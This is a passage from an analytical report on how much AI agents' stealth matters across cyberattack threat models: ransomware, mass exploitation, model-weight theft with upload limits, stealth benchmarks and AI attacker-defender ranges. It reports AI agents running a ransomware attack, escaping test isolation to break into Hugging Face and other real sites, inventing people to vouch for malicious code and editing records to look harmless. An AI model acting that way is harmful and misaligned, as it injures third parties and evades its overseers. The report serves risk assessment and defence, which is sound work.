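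Confirmed cases like this were rare in 2025. Sophos found one verified use of generative AI by an attacker among its cases that year, a deepfake video that the recipient reported. Investigators may miss other uses, because a script written by a model can look much like one written by a person.

In 2026 the security firm Sysdig described what it believes is the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent, and named the attacker JADEPUFFER. According to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, a person chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the initial credentials for breaking in, and the agent ran the rest of the attack. Shivam reports in *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* that the agent entered an internet-facing server through a known, unpatched flaw and collected passwords there. It then moved to a second server,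 where it encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records, left a ransom note and wiped entire databases.

The agent made little effort to hide. Its code contained plain-English notes explaining each step and which databases were most worth destroying. It succeeded because the victim's systems were poorly secured. One storage system still had its factory password, and the second server accepted logins forged with a default key that had been public since 2020, according to Express Computer's *Meet JADEPUFFER*.

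Commentators were most struck by the agent's speed. When a login failed, it found the fault, rewrote its code and got in 31 seconds later. Roey Eliyahu, who runs the security firm Salt Security, told ITPro that defenders now have seconds rather than hours between the first signal and the damage. That seems too strong, because Express Computer mentions sessions weeks apart. If these belonged to the same attack, the victim had ample time to patch the server and change its passwords. It would then have mattered more that the agent went unnoticed, or at least unopposed, than that it fixed the login in 31 seconds.

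The attack was badly botched as extortion. Hindustan Times' *World’s first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory* explains that the agent generated a random key and did not keep it, so paying could not have restored the data. The Bitcoin address in the note is also used as an example in technical documentation, so the model may have copied it from its training data. The victim lost its records whether or not the attacker could collect money. All these details come from Sysdig, and nobody had independently confirmed them when Bug.hr's *AI prvi put samostalno izvela ransomware napad* covered the case.

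Under the one-act formula, an agent that does five days' work in two and a half helps an extortionist exactly as much as one that doubles the time defenders take to evict him. JADEPUFFER provides some evidence that agents can speed up attacks, at least for single steps, but neither AI case includes a measurement of how much agents delay eviction. If Sophos is right that working faster makes intruders easier to detect, a faster agent would also lose part of its advantage against a victim who is watching for intruders.

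## Rapid theft, mass exploitation and open disruption

Ransomware crews usually need days inside a victim's network. Some other attackers need only minutes, and some do their damage openly from the start. Defenders have little time to stop the final stage of these faster or open attacks, but the preparation can be long and stealthy.

### One flaw, thousands of victims

MOVEit Transfer is a program that organisations use to exchange large files, such as payrolls and medical records. On 27 May 2023, during a holiday weekend in the United States, the criminal group Cl0p began copying files from MOVEit servers through a flaw that the program's maker, Progress Software, did not know about. Progress announced the flaw and issued a fix on 31 May. By then Cl0p had probably stolen files from most of its victims, which eventually numbered more than 2,000 organisations.

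The files Cl0p wanted were on the server it broke into, so it did not have to explore the rest of the victim's network. It sometimes took the files within minutes, so each theft had to go unnoticed for minutes or, at most, a long weekend. The flaw had to stay secret for much longer. Kroll, a firm that investigated some of the thefts, found signs in old server logs that the group had been experimenting with the flaw since July 2021.

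The discovery on 31 May let customers whom Cl0p had not yet reached protect themselves by installing the fix or disconnecting their servers. Customers that Cl0p had already stolen from could only warn the people whose records it had taken.

In 2025, extortionists using Cl0p's name stole data through a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to manage their finances and personnel records. Google's investigators traced the thefts back to 9 August or earlier. Executives at the victims began receiving extortion emails on 29 September, and Oracle issued a fix on 4 October. The thefts stayed secret for at least seven weeks, until the thieves' own emails revealed them.

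Installing patches quickly does not protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Kutscher reports that software flaws were the most common way into a network in 2025, at 32% of intrusions, and that attackers began exploiting a flaw on average about seven days before its fix came out.

### Bybit

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea. Several people at Bybit had to approve any transfer from the wallet that held the money, and they did so through a website run by another company, Safe.

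The thieves compromised a Safe developer's computer on 4 February. On 19 February they planted code on Safe's website that would act only on Bybit's transfers. Two days later Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer on their screens but gave the thieves control of the wallet. The thieves removed their code about two minutes later.

They therefore had to stay hidden at Safe for 17 days, and the planted code had to go unnoticed for two. After the theft they had little to hide, since anyone can watch cryptocurrency move on its public ledger. Bybit announced its loss the same day, but nobody could reverse the transfer. In April its chief executive said that less than 4% of the money had been frozen and more than a quarter had become untraceable.

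Suppose Safe took ten days on average to evict intruders. By the one-act formula, a plan that needs 17 days there would succeed 18% of the time, and doubling the mean time to eviction would raise that to 43%. An assessor who timed only the final transfer would miss this effect and conclude that stealth hardly mattered.

### NotPetya

NotPetya, a program that posed as ransomware but destroyed data, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world on 27 June 2017. The American and British governments blame Russia's military. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, puts the estimated cost at more than $10 billion.

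The attackers had first broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used. By 14 April they had put a backdoor into an update to the program, which customers then installed. This access had to stay hidden for about ten weeks, and anyone who found and removed it in that time could have prevented or at least delayed the attack.

Once released, NotPetya spread by itself, using stolen passwords and a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March. Victims noticed at once, because their computers stopped working. The shipping company Maersk still needed more than two hours to disconnect its global network, which was far too slow because disconnecting could save only the machines that NotPetya had not yet reached. By luck, a power cut had already taken Maersk's office in Ghana offline, preserving the only intact copy of the directory that controlled its staff's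 accounts.

The attackers behind NotPetya and the Bybit theft did the stealthy part of their work on a supplier's network, where better monitoring at Maersk or Bybit would not have found them. For attacks like these, a test of an AI agent's stealth should use a defender that resembles the supplier, which may be a small software company with few security staff.

### Denial of service

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with so much traffic that ordinary users cannot get through. In October 2016 attackers used hijacked cameras and home routers to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people in America and Europe could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other services.

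Defenders notice a flood of traffic almost immediately because the service fails. In Schwartau's terms, the detection time D is almost zero, so nearly all of the exposure time is R, the time the defender takes to filter out the traffic or find more capacity. Dyn restored service about two hours after the first flood, and the attackers struck again the same day. As with spying, the harm grows the longer the attack lasts, but making the flood harder to notice would defeat its purpose of disrupting the service.

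The attacker could lose control of the hijacked devices before the flood if their owners noticed and disinfected them. But Dyn estimated that up to 100,000 devices took part, so an attacker on that scale loses almost nothing when one owner restarts a camera.

### When being caught is cheap

Network intruders can also make up for poor stealth by attacking more victims. In the earlier ransomware example, extra stealth raised a five-day attack's chance of success against well-monitored victims from 8% to 29%. An attacker without the extra stealth could get the same number of successes by attacking about three and a half times as many victims. A human crew would need more people to do this, but a crew with AI agents may need only more computing power.

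This works if any victim will do and each failure does the attacker little harm. It doesn't help a spy who wants a particular minister's email. It also works less well if all the attacks depend on the same secret, because one alert victim can expose it and make the others fail. RAND points out that a flaw in widely used software is expensive to find but may cost very little to reuse, though each use risks revealing it.

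The size of that risk depends on how many victims the attacker has at once. Suppose each victim takes 100 days on average to detect an intrusion, and the first detection anywhere exposes the flaw to everyone. The first detection then comes after an average of ten days if there are ten victims, and 72 minutes if there are 2,000. An attacker who doubled the time each victim needed to detect the intrusion would gain ten days with ten victims and 72 minutes with 2,000.

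A spy who uses a secret flaw against ten ministries therefore has good reason to hide well. A group like Cl0p does better to steal from all its victims at once, because it will lose the secret soon anyway and the software's maker will then need time to write a fix. Staying undetected for an extra hour or so hardly matters to such a group. The calculation assumes that all victims are equally watchful, but one of the best-monitored victims will probably be the first to detect the attack. An attacker who wants to preserve a flaw may therefore avoid such targets.

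Exposing a flaw does not close it everywhere, as Littleton found when intruders used one that already had a fix. Exposing a shared tool can sometimes work faster. The WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries in May 2017, according to RAND. A British researcher who examined a copy saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, which turned out to be an off switch, because new copies that could reach it shut themselves down. WannaCry was easy to notice, and because every copy worked the same way, one person's discovery protected computers around the world.

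### Getting back in

An attacker may also be caught repeatedly at the same target and keep returning. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this contest as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password, a computer or a whole network. Either player can take control at any time by making a move. The attacker's move might be a new break-in, and the defender's might be resetting a password or reinstalling a server. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus a penalty for moves, averaged over time.

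Suppose a defender resets a system every ten days, and an attacker who doesn't know the dates breaks in less often than that. Each break-in gives the attacker five days of control on average. If it costs him more than those five days are worth, he should give up. The defender can therefore deter him without detecting him, but only if resets are cheap enough to repeat that often. So van Dijk and colleagues see great promise in virtual machines, which a defender can rebuild from a clean copy much more easily than a physical computer. They also prove that when attacker and defender both move at regular intervals, the one with the higher cost per move gains nothing overall in equilibrium.

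Regular resets are weak against an attacker who learns, each time he attacks, when the defender last reset. He can work out the schedule, strike just after each reset and keep control most of the time. Irregular resets remove this advantage. An attacker can check whether a stolen password still works by trying to log in, but a defender who resets a password does not learn whether anyone had stolen it.

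Researchers still build on the game, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends its regular-interval version to include insiders. But the original game has two limits here. It is intended for attackers who want lasting control, not for a one-time mission such as the Bybit theft. It also lets the attacker regain control instantly, whereas in the later model by Zhang and colleagues each attack takes a random time to succeed.

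That time matters a great deal to the value of stealth, as a simpler calculation shows. It is an original illustration and not part of FlipIt. Suppose an intruder loses access at a constant rate λ and, when outside, regains it at a constant rate ρ. He stays in for 1/λ days on average and out for 1/ρ days, so over a long period he has access for a share of the time equal to

ρ/(ρ + λ)

The table shows what happens when the mean time to eviction doubles from 10 days to 20.

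| Average time to get back in | Share of time with access, eviction after 10 days | Share of time with access, eviction after 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 40% |
| 10 days | 50% | 67% |
| 1 day | 91% | 95% |

The sensitivity to detection is λ/(ρ + λ), which equals the share of time the intruder spends locked out. With eviction after ten days, it is 0.75 in the top row and 0.09 in the bottom row. An intruder who can return within a day gains little from better stealth, so closing the way in helps the defender far more than better detection. If that raised the intruder's return time from one day to 30, his share of time with access would fall from 91% to 25%, with no improvement in detection.

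The formula assumes that getting caught doesn't make the next attempt harder. A defender who has just found an intruder may watch more closely, like the ransomware victim whose security team removed a second group within two hours. In that case λ rises after each detection, and stealth matters more than the formula implies.

### Theft of AI model weights

Stealing an AI model's weights is like stealing a design, so the one-act formula applies. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Most defences against theft work by evicting the intruder sooner, but because weight files are so large, the defender can also make the theft take longer.

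The weights of a leading model could plausibly take up one terabyte, which a thief could send in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. If the developer allows only one gigabyte a day to leave the computers that hold the weights, the theft takes 1,000 days. The table applies the one-act formula, assuming that the thief can use the whole allowance and needs access only while copying.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Chance of success, eviction after 10 days on average | Chance of success, eviction after 20 days on average |
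|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 91% | 95% |
| 50 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 14% | 37% |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | Almost zero | Almost zero |

As with other one-off attacks, extra stealth helps the thief most in the middle case. An assessor can therefore learn little about the risk to a model's weights from measuring an AI agent's stealth without also knowing how fast the thief can move data out.

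RAND recommends limits of this kind in its five security levels, which describe the protection needed against increasingly capable attackers. At level 3, one option lets researchers run any code on the weights but caps total output at, for example, less than 1% of the weights' size per year. Level 4 adds a hardware limit that covers every connection, such as a low-capacity cable, and might allow 5% a year. Level 5 keeps the weights on an isolated network, except for copies in specialised secure hardware, and allows no more than 50 gigabytes to leave that network each month.

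At 5% a year, a full copy would take 20 years, but a thief may not need all of it. Models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to four bits, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size, which cuts the time to two years.

Small output allowances can easily add up to far more than the 1% target. RAND suggests, for example, that approved researchers might each receive one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. For a one-terabyte model, that comes to 60% of the weights' size a year. A thief who controlled every account could take a tenth of the weights in two months.

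A limit on outgoing data must also leave room for the model's answers to customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post about research by Roy Rinberg and colleagues, estimates very roughly that OpenAI sends out a terabyte of text a day. A limit that high would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by only a day. Compressing the text allows a tighter limit. Judging by the researchers' tests on chatbot conversations, compression with a language model would extend the delay to about five days, and specialised versions of that model would extend it to ten. Another method, in which a small model reconstructs a large one's answer from a few yes-or-no replies, might extend it to 250 days, but it does not yet work reliably.

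These worst cases assume that the thief takes over all the outgoing traffic. One reader objected that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A more careful thief might use a tenth of the traffic, but would then need ten times as long. The thief has to choose between hiding well and copying quickly, unless he can get everything out before anyone can respond, in which case, as the post notes, being caught no longer matters to him.

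The idea of relying on the weights' size to prevent theft goes back at least to Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. In it, Ryan Greenblatt gave the idea about a 25% chance of preventing theft over the network relatively cheaply, and about a 60% chance of being a useful defence even without strong guarantees. He added that he was not a security expert. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that limiting output was extremely useful and would barely disturb legitimate work, while others thought it was both ineffective and very disruptive.

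At least one developer has started to limit the data leaving the systems that hold its model weights. Anthropic announced preliminary limits when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It expects them eventually to make it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems. This is an aim rather than a test result, and the announcement does not give the size of the limits.

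The method protects only large files. Rinberg's post describes a 100-megabyte add-on that adapts a public model to one organisation's private needs. At a gigabyte a day, an attacker could copy it out in 2.4 hours. The ideas behind a model are smaller still, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that a valuable training technique can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Limiting network traffic cannot slow such leaks, so the report recommends dividing the knowledge among staff so that few people know all of it.

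A limit on outgoing data also doesn't stop an intruder from secretly running the model on its developer's own computers. Greenblatt thinks this would probably be much less bad than losing the weights, but could still cause huge problems. Like a spy, the intruder benefits only while his access lasts. Under a strict limit, an attacker who would have needed one undisturbed day to steal the weights might therefore have to stay hidden for as long as he wants to use the model.

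## What tests and incidents show about the stealth of AI agents

Anthropic published no dwell times for GTG-1002's victims, so most of the evidence about how well AI agents hide comes from tests. Many of these tests have no defender. Evaluators release the agent into a simulated network (a cyber range) and record how far it gets, or read a transcript of its commands to judge how carefully it behaved. In other tests, security software or another AI agent tries to stop it. In 2026 some agents also acted against real systems that nobody had told them to attack, which gave real defenders a chance to notice them.

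### Networks with nobody on guard

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests advanced models on its own simulated networks, called ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's April 2026 test of the Anthropic model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished it in six of ten attempts and had completed a second range, which focuses on operational technology, in three of ten.

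Nobody defended these ranges, and triggering an alert did not lower an agent's score. An agent that scanned every machine at once would have scored as well as one that moved carefully, so the scores don't measure stealth. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The result still matters for risk, because some real networks are not much better guarded. At the federal agency whose staff missed the alert of 15 July, the alert had no consequences for the intruders for more than two weeks.

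AISI later built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range's machines ran automated endpoint protection, but it had no security team or incident response, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Software could block an agent's action, but nobody would investigate afterwards. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than intended.

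Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The results apply to a network with strong preventive defenses where nobody responds to security alerts.

The test did measure speed, which can substitute for stealth. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. By the one-act formula, if a defender takes 24 hours on average to evict an intruder, the slower attack succeeds 17% of the time and the faster one 53%. If the defender takes ten days on average, they succeed 84% and 94% of the time. The newer model's speed helps a thief as much as making eviction take 2.8 times as long, provided that working faster does not make the model easier to notice, which could not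 be tested on this range. A real theft would also take longer, because the agents only had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password, while a thief would still have to find and copy what he wanted.

### Judging stealth from a transcript

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) scored how agents behaved. Dawson and Wood, two security researchers, built its 14 small tasks from 11 records of real agents that had behaved carelessly while finding flaws for bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report security problems. In each task, an agent has up to 50 turns to find a flaw in a web service and recover a hidden code, which it can do carefully or recklessly.

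Dawson and Wood scored 771 runs by eight models. They had planned 560, but they repeated runs to replace failed ones and kept all the usable results. Three AI models read each transcript and voted on whether the agent had been stealthy. No model both solved the task and was voted stealthy in more than 54% of its runs.

This headline figure mixes hacking skill with stealth. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, separates them.

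| Model | Runs solved | Runs solved and judged stealthy | Share of solved runs judged stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 54% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 35% | 55% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 41% | 35% | 85% |
| All eight models | 68% | 44% | 64% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Trinity have the same headline score, although Sol solved far more tasks and Trinity was far more often judged stealthy when it succeeded. This does not prove that Trinity is more careful, because stealth also varied by task. In one task, every run by every model succeeded and was voted stealthy, while in another, agents succeeded 70% of the time and were never voted stealthy. A model that can solve only the tasks with an obvious careful route will look stealthy even if it is not generally careful. Sol may also have been at a disadvantage, because Dawson and Wood had to run it with its reasoning setting turned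 off.

The judges also penalised conduct that has little to do with hiding. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol made every user an administrator to prove it had found a flaw, then deleted all five accounts. A professional tester should never do this, even where nobody would notice, but a saboteur might want that result and not mind being noticed.

No defence was running, so the benchmark doesn't measure detection rate or detection time. All three judges agreed on 88% of the transcripts, which shows that they applied the rules consistently. But no human expert checked their verdicts, and all three were also among the models tested. Dawson and Wood list comparisons with human experts and with EDR software as future work.

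The instructions didn't mention stealth either, so the benchmark measures how agents behave when nobody asks them to hide, whereas a spy would certainly ask. The 54% applies best to a careless attacker who points an agent at one website with no further guidance, or to an agent that attacks without being told to. It is not a limit on what these models can do or an estimate of how often a defender would catch them.

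### Evasion scores

Irregular, a security firm that tests models with OpenAI, has a set of short tasks that require an agent to evade defences, including existing security and monitoring tools. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports average success rates of 56% for Sol and 54% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for Sol.

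Sol's score differed by five points between the two reports. Irregular does not explain why, but the tasks or settings may have changed. The gaps between models are smaller than five points, so they are not evidence that evasion improved. Other skills improved a great deal over the same period. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware, compared with Sol's 34, and the average score on tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%.

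Stealth did not improve in step with general hacking skill in these models. But each evasion task has a single objective, so a success shows only that an agent got past a tool once. A ransomware crew has to avoid notice for days, through many such steps, and may face a human analyst as well as software. Irregular also noted that Sol had clear limitations in operational security (the care an attacker takes not to reveal himself) and that GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

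### Agents against active defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) put an AI attacker and an AI defender on the same network. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller one. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. The team ran each combination of hacking group and defender once on a simulated company network of about 20 machines and once on a simulated military network of about 15, for 20 runs in all.

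| Network and defender | Minutes to detection in the five runs | Machines lost, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Company, Opus 4.6 | 30, 121, 21, 49, never | 6, 3, 4, 2, 8 |
| Company, alias2-mini | 8, 35, never, 120, never | 12, 6, 11, 10, 10 |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 90, 35, 23, 10, 14 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Military, alias2-mini | no figure, 16, never, no figure, no figure | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten company runs as compromises and all ten military runs as successful defences or stalemates, but two runs don't fit neatly. In one company run, the attacker took two firewalls and got no further, which hardly meets the paper's definition of a compromise. In one military run, the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended.

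Detection time predicted the outcome poorly. The defender that noticed its attacker after eight minutes still lost every machine, including its own. One of the military defenders never noticed its attacker but lost nothing, on a network divided into sections that the attackers could not move between. On the company network, changing the security tools' default passwords beforehand helped more than anything the defenders did later. In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker used default passwords to take over the defender's management software.

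Detection may still have helped the stronger defender. When Opus 4.6 guarded the company network, it lost eight machines in the one run where it never noticed the attacker and fewer than four on average in the others. Alias2-mini lost almost as many machines when it noticed the attacker (9.3 on average) as when it didn't (10.5). A single undetected run is very weak evidence, but the pattern fits Schwartau's point that detection is worth little without an effective reaction.

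These attackers made little effort to hide. None used traditional concealment methods, even when imitating groups known for them, and defenders noticed them mostly through their scanning and password guessing. The detection times were therefore measured with noisy agents against a defender that watched one network full time. They are most relevant to fast takeovers of company networks, such as ransomware attacks, and have little bearing on espionage, even though several of the imitated groups are spies.

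*Synthetic APTs* cannot show how much active defence helps, because every run had a defender. An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), compared networks with and without AI defenders. Attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended networks and 0–55% of the time on defended ones. It describes monitoring as the critical variable in contests between attackers and defenders. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents sometimes got past the protections on individual machines, but they left warning signals under defensive pressure and struggled with long sequences of steps after the break-in.

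AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the test closest to a real workplace. For two weeks, agents attacked a copy of AISI's research platform, guarded by the same detection systems as the real one. They started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route, at a cost of less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

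The same agents therefore look perfectly stealthy in one system's records and fairly noisy in the other's. AISI does not report how long it took for the first alert to appear, so we can't tell from the exercise whether a response would have come soon enough. The exercise is relevant to theft by an insider or by someone who has stolen an employee's account.

### Imitating state hackers

Balassone and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that individuals can now pass for state hackers, and that this undermines attribution based on habits. Analysts often identify a hacking group partly by its habits, which MITRE, an American non-profit, lists in public profiles. In the company runs, 55–80% of the agents' techniques appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating.

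The evidence for impersonation is weak. The team wrote the agents' instructions from the same profiles it used to score them. Many techniques are common to several groups, so the 55–80% means little unless we know how well each run matched the other four profiles. Of the techniques in their assigned profiles that were possible on these networks, the agents used only 4–34%, and Balassone and colleagues say the resulting traces bore little resemblance to those groups. The study did not ask analysts to identify the attackers. Real investigators would also have other evidence, such as custom malware, which these agents never wrote, or the infrastructure that CERT Polska traced after the attacks on Poland's energy sector.

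The evidence better supports a narrower finding, that every agent began with the same scanning and password guessing, whichever group it was imitating. A defender who saw only the start of an attack could not have told the agents apart. If many attackers use the same few models, the early traces of their attacks may well become harder to distinguish. But all the agents here used the same model and framework, which may explain much of the resemblance.

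Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent framework and alias2-mini, and one member works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. The paper declares no competing interests. Both companies benefit if AI attackers seem formidable, and Alias Robotics also benefits from the finding that its small defender did about as well as a leading model. An AI model drafted the report on each run, and a person then checked the report against the logs.

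### Tests of hours and access of months

The longest of these attacks lasted a day or two, but spies often stay for months. The table shows which attack each test most resembles.

| Test | Who or what was watching | Length | Closest real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's The Last Ones | Nobody | About 20 hours of human work | Takeover of a small, unmonitored network |
| AISI's Zero Energy | Endpoint software | 15 or 43 hours, depending on the model | Takeover of a hardened network with no security team |
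| Dawson and Wood | AI judges, afterwards | Up to 50 turns | Careless attack on one website |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | Security tools | One objective | One step of a longer attack |
| Balassone and colleagues | An AI defender | 5.5 hours | Fast takeover of a company network |
| AISI's cloud exercise | Its own monitoring | Within two weeks | Theft using an employee's account |

Even a perfect result in a short test would provide little evidence about long-term access. Suppose an agent goes unnoticed in ten six-hour runs. If defenders detected it at a constant rate, after 20 hours on average, there would still be a 5% chance of this result. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only average detection times below about 20 hours. Mandiant's median for espionage corresponds to an average of 176 days, and ruling out anything shorter would take about 2,100 six-hour runs without detection.

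Those 2,100 runs would still cover only the first six hours of an intrusion. They would miss a saboteur's long wait for a war, during which he would occasionally check his access and the utility might, for example, replace the machine he is using. A short test is more informative when the agent is noisy, because an agent that defenders usually notice and evict within an hour would rarely keep its access through a long wait.

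Evaluators could test long waits directly by leaving an agent in a monitored range for several months. They could also start runs partway through, with the agent's access already in place, and measure how often defenders notice its return visits. The second method costs less, but it requires knowing how often an agent would need to return.

### Agents that nobody had told to attack

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The dates in the first row below come from the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another case that month, in which agents in one of AISI's own tests acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI (2026) describes a third case, from a test that Irregular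 was running.

| Incident | Agents active | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | August |
| Irregular's test | No date given | By 29 July | 4 August |

Hugging Face noticed the attack within five days of its start, compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days. Its monitoring may have been good, or the attack may have been hard to miss. METR, a research organisation that studies AI agents, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents took part. A single quiet agent might have gone unnoticed for much longer, so the five days are a poor measure of how well the same models could hide.

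OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days after the victim had announced it, even though the agents were running in OpenAI's own test. METR found that about 1,200 of these agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A developer should be able to see such activity far more easily than an outside victim can, but these dates suggest that OpenAI's monitoring was weaker than the victim's.

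Hugging Face also had trouble responding to the attack. According to Dawson and Wood, its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety restrictions initially blocked them from doing so. Defenders who depend on such tools may respond more slowly than they expect, even if they detect the intruder quickly.

In AISI's case, the agents had a simulated network to attack and open internet access for downloading tools. In ten of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

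The activity went on for up to three days. AISI's general security monitoring then detected it because the agent was sending unusual data through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert. Nothing was monitoring the test itself, so the three days reflect a gap in AISI's monitoring more than any skill at hiding. AISI has since added real-time monitoring of its tests and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

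When somebody publicly challenged this agent's code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In StealthBench, by contrast, agents that were not told to hide were often careless. Agents may start to conceal their activity when discovery would stop them from finishing a task, but one agent's behaviour is not enough to establish this.

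Stopping an agent also did not remove everything it had left behind. One agent left accounts and messages on GitHub, which hosts the software project, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. These agents' work could outlast them even if they did not stay hidden for long.

The Irregular case involved the least skill. The firm had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The fictional target in one test shared its name with a real website, so the model broke into that site through a basic flaw, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. OpenAI says the affected parties were notified, and it does not mention the site's owner noticing the break-in first. If the owner first learned of it from that notice, the model went unnoticed even though it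 had no reason to hide.

### Deterring an agent

Human intruders who are caught can lose their freedom or career as well as their access, and this deters some people from ever attempting an attack. An AI agent does not face prison, and sanctions or public blame do not influence it unless its training or instructions make it consider them. If discovery matters to an agent at all, it is probably because someone might stop it before it finishes. So easier attribution or harsher penalties, which may restrain a foreign intelligence service, have no direct effect on the agent.

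Deterrence also requires the intruder to know that the attack is real, because an intruder who thinks it is an exercise has no reason to fear the police. The model in Irregular's test appears to have believed that the website was part of a simulation. AISI cannot yet say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought the situation was fictional.

The people and companies that run agents can still be deterred. A criminal who sends an agent to steal data faces the same sentence as one who steals it himself, if investigators can identify him. A developer whose agents escape a test may face lawsuits, regulators and angry customers, so it has good reason to watch them closely. But this deterrence works through the precautions a developer takes beforehand, and it cannot restrain an agent that has already escaped.

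Detecting an undirected agent, then, matters mainly because it lets somebody stop the agent. The operator is best placed to do this because it can end every run at once. If the operator is watching and can act within minutes, the agent gains little by hiding from victims, as is also true when an AI provider monitors it.

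## How much weight to give stealth measurements in each threat model

If evaluators find that defenders take twice as long to notice a new AI model's intrusions as the previous model's, the developer should raise its estimate of expected harm. The size of the increase should depend on the threat model. It may be almost nothing for a thief who needs ten minutes, but severalfold for a saboteur who has to keep his access for a year. A score that gave stealth the same weight in both cases would be misleading. Car industry engineers used a score with this flaw for decades before they replaced it.

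### Detection scores in car manufacturing

Manufacturers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a product or process could fail and decide which to fix first. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), the method dates from 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. A team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often its cause arises) and for detection. A detection score of 10 means that the factory's checks will probably miss the fault. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and teams traditionally started with the failures that had the highest numbers.

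In Barsalou's example, a fault that scores 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection threatens lives, but the factory has an excellent way of catching it. Customers barely notice a fault that scores 2, 6 and 10, and the factory rarely catches it. Both get 120, because multiplication treats the three scores as equally important. Some organisations responded by leaving out detection and multiplying severity by occurrence. Quality Digest (2020) describes an older practice in which any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its overall number. AIAG (2008), the manual of an American car-industry group, already suggested that teams should not use the number as their main measure of risk.

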